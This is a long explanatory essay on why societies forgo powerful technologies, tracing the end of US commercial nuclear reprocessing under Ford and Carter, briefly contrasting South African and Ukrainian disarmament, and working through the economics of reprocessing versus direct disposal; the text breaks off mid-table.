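# Why societies give up powerful technologies: US nuclear reprocessing and the disarmament of South Africa and Ukraine

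## The three cases and the claim that public will stopped them

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build or use. Some of the best-known examples are nuclear. In the 1970s the United States stopped commercial reprocessing, the chemical separation of used reactor fuel into uranium, plutonium and waste. In 1990 and 1991 South Africa took apart nuclear weapons it had built in secret. Between 1992 and 1996 Ukraine sent Russia the Soviet warheads left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

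Writers on technology policy cite such cases against the belief that a society will eventually use whatever it can invent. In its strongest form, the claim is that a society can refuse a technology, and keep refusing it, even when the science is sound, the technology has proved useful, and it would bring wealth or military power. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar argument in The Guardian in July 2025, writing that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that people have restrained valuable technologies before.

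The claim draws much of its force from past forecasts that these technologies would spread. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, collects several in an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make an atomic weapon had yet resisted the temptation. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025), planners expected up to 1,000 American reactors by the end of the twentieth century and thought reprocessing essential to fuel them. Engineers gave early reactors small storage pools because they assumed that the used fuel would soon go to a reprocessing plant. Some advocates of reprocessing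 now blame politics for the outcome. The 2026 brief *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy* says that no scientific or technological challenge remains in managing used fuel and that the key factor is political will.

The claim assumes that the technology was valuable to those who gave it up and that popular will stopped it. Robichaud's own explanation casts doubt on both assumptions. He says most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. A government that decides a weapon's disadvantages outweigh its advantages gives up little by forgoing it, and it can make that decision without asking the public.

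### Spent fuel, plutonium and enriched uranium

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits readily and sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Inside the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium.

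*Properties of spent reactor fuel*, from the French physics institute IN2P3, describes what happens to one tonne of fuel during about three years in a reactor. Of its 35 kilograms of uranium-235, 25 kilograms split. The spent fuel that comes out contains about 955 kilograms of uranium, 10 kilograms of plutonium, and highly radioactive waste made up of 34 kilograms of fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms) and 800 grams of other heavy elements.

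Reprocessing separates spent fuel into plutonium, uranium and waste. Operators can turn the plutonium and uranium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and set the waste in glass for burial. Present-day reactors can use the recovered material only once, and recycling it repeatedly requires fast reactors. Planners in the 1950s and 1960s had in mind breeders, fast reactors that make more plutonium than they burn, because they feared that uranium would run short. Each breeder needed a first load of plutonium that only reprocessing could supply. The alternative to reprocessing is the once-through fuel cycle, in which a utility uses the fuel once, stores it and eventually buries it whole.

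Reprocessing separates plutonium from the fission products in spent fuel, whose radiation makes the plutonium hard to steal or handle. The Congressional Research Service notes that separated plutonium can be used in ordinary reactors, breeders or weapons, given the expertise and the facilities. American utilities hold about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, which at 1 per cent contains some 950 tonnes of plutonium. The world's stock of separated plutonium, military and civilian, was 560 tonnes at the end of 2022.

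Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is the other weapon material. US law sets the threshold at 20 per cent uranium-235, according to Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017). A glossary from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, classes both plutonium and HEU as "direct-use" material, meaning that a state could use either in an explosive without further enrichment. A state seeking nuclear weapons therefore needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, all of which have civilian uses. The American argument over reprocessing concerned plutonium, while South Africa built its bombs with HEU.

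### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits and forbids

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

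The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and material accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material has not gone from peaceful uses into weapons. In return, the treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can build both kinds of plant under inspection and, as Robichaud points out in Asterisk, come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

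These terms affected the three cases differently. The treaty did not limit US reprocessing, so US restraint was a choice of domestic and foreign policy. South Africa stayed outside the treaty while it built its weapons. Because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Ukraine was not an independent state in 1967, so its only options were to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state or stay out.

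Observers judge the treaty's record by different standards. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) puts membership at 191 states and describes the treaty as under strain, with recent reviews ending without consensus. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, counts four new nuclear powers since ratification and concludes that the treaty is a poor model for AI. Robichaud is impressed that there are only nine nuclear states, because forecasters in the 1960s expected many more.

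### Three kinds of giving up

In the American case, the commercial reprocessing industry had barely begun. Nuclear Fuel Services ran a plant at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972, with a capacity of 300 tonnes a year. The plant processed about 640 tonnes in those six years, according to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023). It then closed for modifications and never reopened. General Electric completed a second plant at Morris, Illinois, but it never worked. A third, at Barnwell, South Carolina, would have handled 1,500 tonnes a year, but its builders abandoned it before it opened. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a civilian programme. Between 1976 and 1981, one US president discouraged commercial reprocessing, the next deferred it, and the third permitted it again. No commercial plant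 has operated in the United States since West Valley.

South Africa gave up six finished warheads that it had built itself. Robichaud dates their dismantling to 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and turned against the programme, but technicians did the work in 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. In March 1993, de Klerk told parliament and the public for the first time that the weapons had existed.

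Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had built and that Moscow could still order launched. At independence in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, and thousands of shorter-range tactical weapons on its territory. The tactical weapons had left for Russia by May 1992, and the last strategic warhead followed in June 1996. Asterisk groups Ukraine with Belarus and Kazakhstan as states that traded stranded Soviet weapons for economic and security assistance.

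The three countries therefore gave up quite different things. The United States gave up a source of reactor fuel that fresh uranium could readily replace, and it kept its military plutonium, 38.4 tonnes of which was still available for weapons at the end of 2022. France, Russia and others continued reprocessing. South Africa gave up an entire nuclear weapons capability that it had paid for and controlled. Ukraine gave up custody of warheads that it could not fire without Moscow, along with any use it might later have found for them.

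Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied several halted technologies, argues in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation. Of the three cases, only the American one resembles a block on innovation. South Africa and Ukraine already had the weapons, so they are the harder and more interesting test if the weapons were worth keeping.

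### Four questions for each case

Giving up a technology counts as restraint only if the technology worked. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable, and so undercount restraint. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a principled refusal when a project simply failed. The technology also has to have worked for whoever held it. American military plants had separated plutonium since the Second World War, which shows that the chemistry worked but not whether a private company could reprocess fuel profitably. The warheads in Ukraine could presumably have exploded, but not on Kyiv's order.

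*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's study of nuclear power for AI Impacts, counts a technology as a resisted temptation only if some actor expected to capture substantial value from it and held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. In a companion piece, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts concedes that its own examples are weakest on whether any actor expected to capture that value. A technology might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to society, but if no company or ministry can collect much of that, nobody with the power to act is much tempted. Whether the technology was worth having for those who gave it up depends, for reprocessing, on how it compares with the price of fresh uranium and, for the two arsenals, on how they compare with the security, money and diplomatic standing that Pretoria and Kyiv could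 get by disarming.

Public will means a public preference expressed through polls, elections, referendums, protest or the acts of an elected legislature. To credit it with stopping a technology, we need evidence that the public held a preference about that particular technology before the decision. We also need votes, minutes or testimony showing that the people who decided acted on that preference, or on fear of it.

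Italy's rejection of nuclear power clearly fits the claim that public will stopped it. In 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 per cent of the vote on each of three referendum questions, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new reactors, 94 per cent voted against them in 2011. A government can also decide without the public, as France's did when it announced the Messmer Plan, its vast reactor programme of the 1970s, with no public or parliamentary debate. American nuclear power falls in between. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, as regulators tightened the safety rules, and AI Impacts cannot tell whether activists brought this about deliberately or the regulator simply had no reason to care about cost.

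The test also excludes general support for nuclear energy, which Gallup found near a record high among Americans in 2025, because liking reactors does not imply a view on separating plutonium. Small groups can stop a technology without public support. AI Impacts attributes the near-absence of research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, largely to climate scientists and activist groups. A vote in parliament counts as popular will under the definition, but its timing matters because legislators may be ratifying a deal that ministers have already made. In a secret programme such as South Africa's, the public can have no preference about the weapons themselves, so only broader pressure, such as opposition to the government that held them, could qualify.

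**Did the decision last?** Maas defines restraint as withholding a technology indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing AI, also counts slowing a technology or steering it in a particular direction. This broader definition fits these cases better, since few governments can bind their successors for good. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities in November 2026 to consider withdrawal.

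Restraint can also continue after the rule that imposed it is lifted. President Reagan ended the American ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but hardly any company pursued it over the next four decades. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped its work on new licensing rules for reprocessing plants, citing the cost of writing them and limited industry interest. In January 2026 the Department of Energy began looking for states to host campuses that would each house the whole fuel cycle, including reprocessing.

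## How the United States stopped commercial reprocessing

The federal government spent twenty years trying to create the industry it halted in the 1970s. A 1946 law had reserved nuclear materials for the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies hold them under licence, and in 1956 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), announced a programme to bring companies into reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, offered companies access to its laboratories and a first supply of spent fuel. It had promised utilities that it would take care of their spent fuel, and it wanted private plants to take over the job. Judge Yannello set out this history in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, a later lawsuit over the Barnwell plant.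 For the purposes of that case, the government agreed that its encouragement had amounted to "inducement".

### West Valley, Morris and Barnwell

New York State saw reprocessing as a way to attract industry. By 1961 it had acquired 3,345 acres near Buffalo, and Nuclear Fuel Services finished the West Valley plant there in 1966 at a cost of about $33 million, according to the West Valley Citizen Task Force. Although West Valley was the first "commercial" plant, it depended on the government for much of its work. More than half of the fuel it processed came from the federal reactor site at Hanford, Washington, according to *West Valley, NY case study* in the American Ceramic Society's *ACerS Bulletin*. The rest came from power reactors, so the Congressional Research Service is wrong to state that West Valley never processed commercial fuel.

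Nuclear Fuel Services shut its West Valley plant in 1972 to enlarge it and make it more reliable. Regulators then asked for further changes, including better protection against earthquakes, and the company estimated that compliance could cost $600 million, about eighteen times the price of the original plant. In 1976 it told New York that it was leaving the business. It left behind 750 unprocessed fuel assemblies and 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste in steel tanks. New York refused to take possession, and Congress passed a law in 1980 to deal with the site. In 2001, federal auditors put the total clean-up cost at $4.5 billion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of Reprocessing and Cleanup in West Valley, NY*.

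The AEC authorised General Electric's plant at Morris, Illinois, in 1967. In 1972 the company decided not to seek an operating licence and instead obtained a licence to store spent fuel there. Both the West Valley and Morris plants had stopped for technical, commercial and regulatory reasons before any president discouraged reprocessing.

Barnwell was much larger. Its owner, Allied-General Nuclear Services, was a joint venture involving Allied Chemical and General Atomic. The government suggested partners and released part of its Savannah River weapons site in South Carolina for the plant. It also gave one of the partners a contract to manage a federal reprocessing plant in Idaho so that the company could gain experience. Allied-General received a construction permit in December 1970, started building in 1971 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

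Allied-General's construction permit did not entitle it to operate the plant. Under the 1954 Act, a company needed a separate operating licence once it had finished building, and the regulator had to refuse one that would harm "the common defense and security". In July 1971 a federal court struck down many of the AEC's environmental rules. The AEC promptly adopted new ones, and that November it let Allied-General carry on building "at their own risk" while the AEC considered the plant's environmental impact. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) later cited that condition.

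### India's test and the plutonium study

India conducted a nuclear test in May 1974. It had separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant, from fuel used in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Over the next few years, French and West German firms negotiated to sell reprocessing technology to Pakistan and Brazil, so other countries might soon be able to do the same.

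American regulators had already begun a study that would delay Barnwell. In February 1974 the AEC decided that it could not approve large-scale plutonium recycling without first examining its environmental effects. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The AEC called its statement the Generic Environmental Statement on Mixed Oxide Fuel, or GESMO. The AEC held hearings on licences for individual plants at the same time, as Judge Adams (1979) explained in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

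The AEC staff published a first draft of the plutonium recycling study in August 1974, without a detailed analysis of what might happen if someone stole plutonium or diverted it to weapons. The President's Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, objected that this threat was grave enough to decide whether plutonium recycling was acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, agreed to add an analysis of safeguards. It also proposed to license some commercial recycling before finishing the study.

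Environmental groups sued, and in May 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not issue such interim licences until GESMO was complete, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (1976). The Supreme Court later set that judgment aside because events had overtaken it. But the ruling had already left Barnwell waiting for a study with no firm end date, five months before President Ford first spoke against reprocessing. Citizens had a real but indirect influence. Congress had passed a general law on environmental review, and a few organised groups used it to slow a decision that most voters had probably never heard of.

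### Ford withdraws federal support

As late as mid-1976, the White House was considering more help for the industry. Robert Seamans, head of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had inherited the AEC's promotional work, recommended a programme to provide reprocessing in the United States. Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, and Cannon, his domestic policy chief, forwarded the idea and urged Ford to start work on it at once (Scowcroft and Cannon 1976). In April, ERDA had agreed to lend uranium to the Barnwell plant for its start-up.

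Ford ordered a review of nuclear policy that summer, and the advice he received changed. In a memo that the State Department has since published, his advisers called reprocessing "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years. They warned that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting uncertainty about reprocessing and waste. California had voted on an anti-nuclear measure in June, and six more states would vote on such measures in November. The advisers also expected other countries to expand nuclear power whatever the United States did.

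The presidential campaign added a second source of pressure. On 25 September Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, promised in San Diego to stop the Barnwell plant until it was needed and safe, and then to allow it only under multinational control. According to an essay published by PBS, few people noticed the promise, and those who did took it for campaign rhetoric. Martinez's (2002) *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* describes it as a way to win over environmentalists while reassuring the nuclear industry that Carter still supported reactors.

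In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* of 28 October, five days before the election, Ford (1976) announced that the country should no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step in the nuclear fuel cycle". He said it should go ahead only if the world could control the risk of weapons spreading, and that preventing that spread had to come before economic interests. He told ERDA to change programmes that had assumed reprocessing would happen, to encourage more storage for spent fuel, and to study ways of recovering energy from it without separating plutonium. He made no change to research on breeder reactors.

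Ford's statement applied to the agencies under his control. It did not bind the NRC, an independent regulator, or forbid Allied-General to seek a licence. Ford had more direct power over exports. His administration had already prohibited the export of reprocessing technology, and he now asked every other supplier to avoid new sales of reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years. Congress had adjourned without passing the nuclear export law he wanted, so he relied on executive authority and diplomacy.

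### Carter's deferral and the NRC's order

Carter won the election and announced his own policy on 7 April 1977. In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), he said that the United States would "defer indefinitely the commercial reprocessing and recycling" of plutonium from its power programme. The federal government would neither encourage nor fund the completion of Barnwell as a reprocessing plant. Carter also postponed commercial breeder reactors, redirected research towards fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapon material, and kept the export embargo.

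Carter said experience had shown that a "viable and economic" nuclear programme could do without reprocessing. Ford had already argued that the danger of reprocessing outweighed its benefit, and Carter added that the benefit was small. That claim made the decision much easier to defend. The next section considers whether he was right about the economics.

Congress supported restraint abroad more consistently than it supported giving up reprocessing at home. It passed a 1978 authorisation bill for ERDA that would have allowed construction of a breeder reactor and a reprocessing facility. Carter, whose most direct control was over funding, vetoed it, and the Congressional Research Service regards that veto, rather than his April statement, as what blocked the projects. In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which endorsed the search for alternatives to an economy based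 on separated plutonium, tightened export rules, and gave the United States a say over whether other countries could reprocess nuclear material it had supplied.

The NRC had to decide Barnwell's licence application, so neither the April statement nor the veto settled it. Five days after Carter's announcement, a public interest group asked the NRC to end the GESMO proceeding. The NRC postponed its hearings and asked for the president's views. In October 1977 Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, replied that ending the proceeding would help the president's efforts against proliferation, and that letting it continue might make other nations doubt that the United States was serious.

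On 23 December 1977 the NRC terminated GESMO and most of the related licensing proceedings. It promised to reconsider the question in about two years, when an international study of fuel cycles and a parallel American one were due to finish. This order affected Barnwell more directly than any other step. Allied-General's plant there was nearly complete, but the NRC, the only body that could license it, had stopped considering the application.

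The NRC published its explanation the following May. It gave "substantial deference" to the president because he spoke for the country in foreign affairs, and it judged that holding hearings before it knew the studies' results would waste effort. It made no finding that Barnwell was unsafe or that plutonium recycling was unacceptable.

Commissioner Richard Kennedy voted for the order but wanted to "defer" the proceedings rather than "terminate" them, because "terminate" made it look as though the NRC had reached a final decision. The majority did not explain why it preferred "terminate". Adams assumed that it had accepted the argument that anything less would make foreign governments doubt American sincerity.

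### What the court upheld

Westinghouse, which wanted to build a reprocessing plant at Anderson, South Carolina, challenged the order together with Allied-General and the group Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy. Twenty electric utilities supported them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the states of New York, Texas and Wisconsin defended the NRC. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 1979.

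The companies argued that the law required the NRC to license any qualified applicant unless it found a danger to security or public safety. The court agreed that this rule applied to final decisions. But it held that an agency could pause while it worked out its standards, and it cited a Supreme Court case that had allowed a moratorium of two and a half years on natural gas rate filings.

They also argued that the commissioners had simply obeyed the president, even though Congress had made the NRC independent. Adams replied that independence did not require the NRC to ignore the president's position. He found no evidence that Carter had interfered improperly or that the NRC had given in to him. The commissioners had considered Carter's view, agreed with it and checked that Congress had not decided otherwise.

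The companies also claimed that the NRC needed an environmental impact statement before it could end the proceeding. Adams pointed out that GESMO was itself the environmental impact statement, so the companies were asking the NRC to prepare one statement before delaying another.

The companies suspected that the "moratorium" was really a permanent refusal. For Barnwell, the most important part of the judgment was Adams's statement that the NRC could not end licence applications "simply by declaring an open-ended moratorium". Adams added that the companies could return to court if the pause became unreasonable. The judges upheld a delay of about two years but did not decide whether the United States should reprocess. Adams said that such choices belonged to "the political branches of government".

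The two studies finished in early 1980, and the NRC asked the White House whether its position had changed. Eizenstat said it had not. When the NRC invited comments on reopening the proceeding, Allied-General asked only for more time. By then the company was discussing selling the plant to the government, which was considering using it to store utilities' spent fuel. Carter had refused to fund Barnwell's completion, but the Department of Energy spent about $100 million on research there between 1977 and 1983.

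### Reagan's reversal and the "Carter ban"

On 8 October 1981 President Reagan announced that he was lifting an "indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing that he said earlier administrations had imposed. He wanted private companies to take the lead, according to the text published by the Reagan Library (1981). He also asked for a study of whether the government could buy plutonium for its breeder programme from private plants, which might give them a stable market. *Reagan expected to lift nuclear-recycling curb* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1981) reported that a leaked draft had gone further, with a promise to make reprocessing profitable through government purchases.

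A week after Reagan's announcement, Allied wrote to the energy secretary that it had concluded Barnwell could not go ahead as a private project and that reprocessing was commercially impracticable. It halted the work. The NRC did not reopen GESMO, and Allied-General never formally asked it to. Instead, the company sued the government for $500 million in March 1983, claiming that officials had in effect taken its property.

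Judge Yannello ruled against the company because it had built the plant under a law that already allowed the regulator to refuse a licence on security grounds. An appeals court agreed in 1988 and described officials' encouragement as "jawboning" that fell short of a promise. For the purposes of the case, both sides accepted that the government had used domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations with other countries.

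People often call all this the "Carter ban". The Monitor used similar words in 1981, and Reagan's statement helped establish the term. As late as December 2024, Tom Clements (2024), who directs a group that monitors the Savannah River site, wrote in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* that "a US prohibition against reprocessing has held" since Reagan's reversal.

Ford began the change of policy before Carter took office, and Reagan later blamed "previous administrations" in the plural. Carter issued no order forbidding companies to reprocess, and Congress never passed such a law. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped Allied-General in 1977 by refusing, at Carter's request, to continue licensing its plant at Barnwell. The government went on reprocessing for its own weapons, including at Savannah River, next door to Barnwell. Since 1981 federal policy has allowed commercial reprocessing,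 but companies have generally thought it cheaper to use fuel once, as Wagner (2024) told a congressional committee.

Politics also made a difference. Allied-General went to court for a licence in 1978 and 1979, so it expected to gain something from reprocessing, and the government stood in its way. The company's withdrawal in 1981 does not prove that the plant would have failed in 1977, because four years of delay had added costs and shown investors how quickly a new president could change the rules. Yet the company also declined to continue once it had the president's support, and it said that private money was not enough. Most likely, federal policy stopped Barnwell from opening on schedule, and poor economics kept it from opening later.

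### Would other countries follow the example?

Ford and Carter wanted other countries to change course too. Ford admitted that no single nation, "not even the United States", could control the spread of reprocessing technology. By then, American companies supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports. If the United States could not stop other countries from buying or building reprocessing plants, it had to persuade them not to. Officials thought this would fail if the United States reprocessed fuel itself.

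The NRC put the argument most clearly. American diplomats were telling other countries that reprocessing had small economic benefits and serious dangers. If American companies kept building reprocessing plants, foreign governments would conclude that the benefits were larger than the diplomats admitted. Carter also offered to expand American production of enriched uranium and guarantee deliveries, so that countries without their own uranium could feel secure without plutonium. According to a British file, *Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928* (2023), an American paper to other governments presented the domestic decisions and the offer of consultation together.

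The argument depends on how much other governments cared about American conduct. A country that wanted reprocessing for energy security, or as a route to a bomb, might not care whether Barnwell opened. The main cases are countries that already had programmes and countries that were trying to buy a plant.

France continued commercial reprocessing after the United States stopped. It enlarged its plant at La Hague in the following years and sold reprocessing to foreign utilities. In 1992 a public power authority on Long Island tried to send slightly used fuel from its closed Shoreham reactor to the French company Cogema, but President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed the contract.

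Japan was about to start a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977. Much of its fuel had come from the United States, which gave Washington the right to approve or refuse reprocessing. After months of negotiation, Carter agreed to let the plant run on a limited scale. Japan later began building a much larger one at Rokkasho. West Germany gave up its large plant at Wackersdorf only in 1989, after years of local protest and rising costs. Its utilities then sent fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing.

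Carter hoped to keep additional countries from starting to reprocess, but he did not expect those already doing so to stop. At his press conference on 7 April, he said he was not trying to impose his will on countries that already had reprocessing plants, and named Japan, France, Britain and West Germany. This exception was awkward because the exempted governments were among those selling the technology.

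The United States was also less strict in practice than in its speeches. Before 1977 ERDA had been approving foreign reprocessing of American-supplied fuel without enough regard for the weapons risk, according to *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy* (2011), and environmental groups petitioned for stricter rules in spring 1977. The 1978 Act required American consent, but Carter exempted the European Community in 1980 so that nuclear trade could continue, and his successors renewed the exemption until 1995.

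South Korea's decision to forgo reprocessing is the clearest success of American policy, but it came too early to have been prompted by American example. Seoul had agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France and gave it up in January 1976 under heavy American pressure, while the United States was still helping Barnwell. Ford's statement that October welcomed the decisions of South Korea and Taiwan to forgo reprocessing.

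Pakistan also had a contract with France for a large plutonium plant. France withdrew in 1978, after American pressure and growing doubts about Pakistan's intentions, but Pakistan was already working on uranium enrichment and made its first weapons that way. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Carter's administration pressed West Germany to drop the enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it refused. Brazil's programme later ran short of money, and Brazil never finished the planned reprocessing plant.

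The best evidence that the American example influenced other countries comes from the suppliers. In December 1976, less than two months after Ford asked exporters to show restraint, France announced that it would approve no new exports of reprocessing plants. West Germany did the same in June 1977, two months after Carter's statement. Both decisions left existing contracts in place but closed the market to new buyers. American restraint at home may have made those requests easier to accept, because American companies would not profit if France or West Germany withdrew. Still, the United States had been pressing both governments since the first meeting of nuclear suppliers in London in April 1975, and India's test had also alarmed them.

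Spurgeon Keeny wrote in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that two decades had shown the wisdom of Carter's policy, which rejected the belief that cheap nuclear power would need plutonium fuel. The United States ran the world's largest nuclear programme without reprocessing, and governments deciding on their first reactors could see that this worked. The example could plausibly have influenced them, but its effect is hard to measure because cheap uranium would have pushed them in the same direction.

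Reagan's officials took the opposite view in 1981, arguing that American influence came from being a reliable supplier and an active participant in nuclear trade. They said they would stop trying to inhibit reprocessing in advanced countries that posed no proliferation risk. Ford had also said that American influence came mainly from the country's strong position as a supplier. The record of the 1970s fits that explanation better than the argument that the United States could lead by example. Washington got its way where it could withhold something a government needed, as it could with South Korea. It made little headway with France or with West Germany's existing contract with Brazil, where it had less to withhold.

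## Whether reprocessing was worth its cost

President Carter's 1977 claim that nuclear power could prosper without reprocessing was a forecast about prices. Critics have often replied that he gave up a proven technology. "Proven" can mean that the chemistry works, that reprocessing saves uranium and leaves less waste to bury, or that a utility that recycles its spent fuel makes cheaper electricity than one that stores and buries it.

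The chemistry of reprocessing is well established. France and Britain have reprocessed thousands of tonnes of spent fuel with PUREX, a process developed in the American weapons programme. Reprocessing saves some uranium, but experts disagree about how much it helps with waste. Whether it pays depends on the costs of uranium and reprocessing plants, both of which have changed a great deal since 1977.

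### The breakeven condition

Bunn, Fetter and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Reprocessing vs. Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, compared what a reactor owner would pay on each route, in a Harvard study that the US Department of Energy funded. Per kilogram of spent fuel, reprocessing costs no more than using the fuel once if

R + H ≤ D + P + U

- R is the price of reprocessing, including transport to the plant.
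- H is the cost of disposing of the waste that reprocessing leaves.
- D is the cost of storing and burying the spent fuel, which the utility avoids.
- P is the value of the recovered plutonium after the utility has paid to make it into MOX fuel.
- U is the value of the recovered uranium.

The plutonium and uranium are valuable only because they replace fuel that the utility would otherwise make from mined uranium. When mined uranium gets more expensive, so does that fuel, and their values, P and U, rise. The breakeven uranium price is the price at which the two sides are equal.

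Bunn and colleagues illustrated this with round figures. Reprocessing costs $1,000 and disposing of its waste costs $200. Storing the spent fuel instead would cost $200 and burying it $400, so the difference, D, is $600. The recovered plutonium and uranium must therefore be worth at least $600 for reprocessing to break even.

Uranium makes up about 95 per cent of spent fuel, so U is 0.95 times the uranium price. This slightly overstates U, because uranium that has been in a reactor contains unwanted isotopes. P depends on how the cost of MOX fuel compares with that of the ordinary fuel it replaces. Making one kilogram of MOX fuel costs $1,500 and uses the plutonium from about six kilograms of spent fuel. A kilogram of ordinary fuel needs seven kilograms of natural uranium, plus $885 of conversion, enrichment and fabrication. With uranium at $50 a kilogram, the ordinary fuel costs $1,235,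 which is $265 less than the MOX fuel. Dividing that difference by six kilograms of spent fuel gives a P of about minus $44. U is about $48, so the recovered material is worth less than $4 per kilogram of spent fuel, but it needs to be worth $600.

The plutonium recovered by reprocessing has no value until uranium reaches $88 a kilogram, and reprocessing as a whole breaks even at $332. The price has to rise that far because uranium accounts for only $350 of the $1,235 cost of ordinary fuel.

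The full model, which includes interest charges, isotopes and other complications, gives a breakeven uranium price of $368. The result depends most on the price of reprocessing. The breakeven price falls to about $90 if reprocessing costs $500 a kilogram and rises to about $950 if it costs $2,000. Changing the cost of MOX fuel or the savings on waste disposal within plausible limits moves the result by about $70 either way. When Bunn and colleagues randomly varied all the inputs except the reprocessing price, the breakeven price was above $220 in 95 per cent of cases.

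They also made several assumptions that favoured reprocessing. They included no cost for storing separated plutonium or for the extra security and licensing that MOX fuel requires. They added the cost of 40 years of dry storage to the once-through route, although most new reactors already have room for all the spent fuel they will produce.

With uranium at $40 a kilogram, reprocessing added 0.13 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $13 more if all its electricity were nuclear. A one-gigawatt reactor would pay roughly $10 million more a year, and its spent fuel costs would rise by more than 80 per cent. A government that wants reprocessing for other reasons can easily afford the extra cost, but a company competing to sell electricity has good reason to avoid it.

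### Uranium prices then and now

Traders quote uranium in dollars per pound of oxide, and multiplying by 2.6 gives dollars per kilogram of uranium. The price rose from about $7 a pound in 1973 to more than $40 by the time Carter spoke in 1977. The 1977 price is roughly $250 a kilogram in 2003 dollars, so reprocessing looked much closer to being economical then than it did later, and Carter's forecast was bold. By the end of 1981 the price had fallen below $25 a pound, which helps explain why Allied-General gave up on Barnwell that year.

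In 2003 uranium cost $25 to $35 a kilogram, and Bunn and colleagues thought even $130 was unlikely for many decades. On 30 October 2026 it traded at about $240 a kilogram ($92.35 a pound), according to FocusEconomics' *Uranium Prices*. Crux Investor's *AI Power Demand Lifts Uranium Term Price to $96.50 per Pound* (2026) reported that prices in long-term contracts reached $96.50 a pound at the end of August, above their 2007 peak, not adjusted for inflation.

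Prices have risen by roughly 75 per cent since 2003, so the breakeven price of $368 is about $640 in today's money, and today's uranium price of $240 is about $137 in 2003 dollars. Uranium has reached the level that Bunn and colleagues thought was many decades away, but it is still less than half the breakeven price. The table applies their simplified example to three uranium prices, with every amount in 2003 dollars per kilogram.

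| | Uranium at $50 | Uranium at $137 (late 2026) | Uranium at $332 (breakeven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing and its waste, R + H | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Storage and burial avoided, D | 600 | 600 | 600 |
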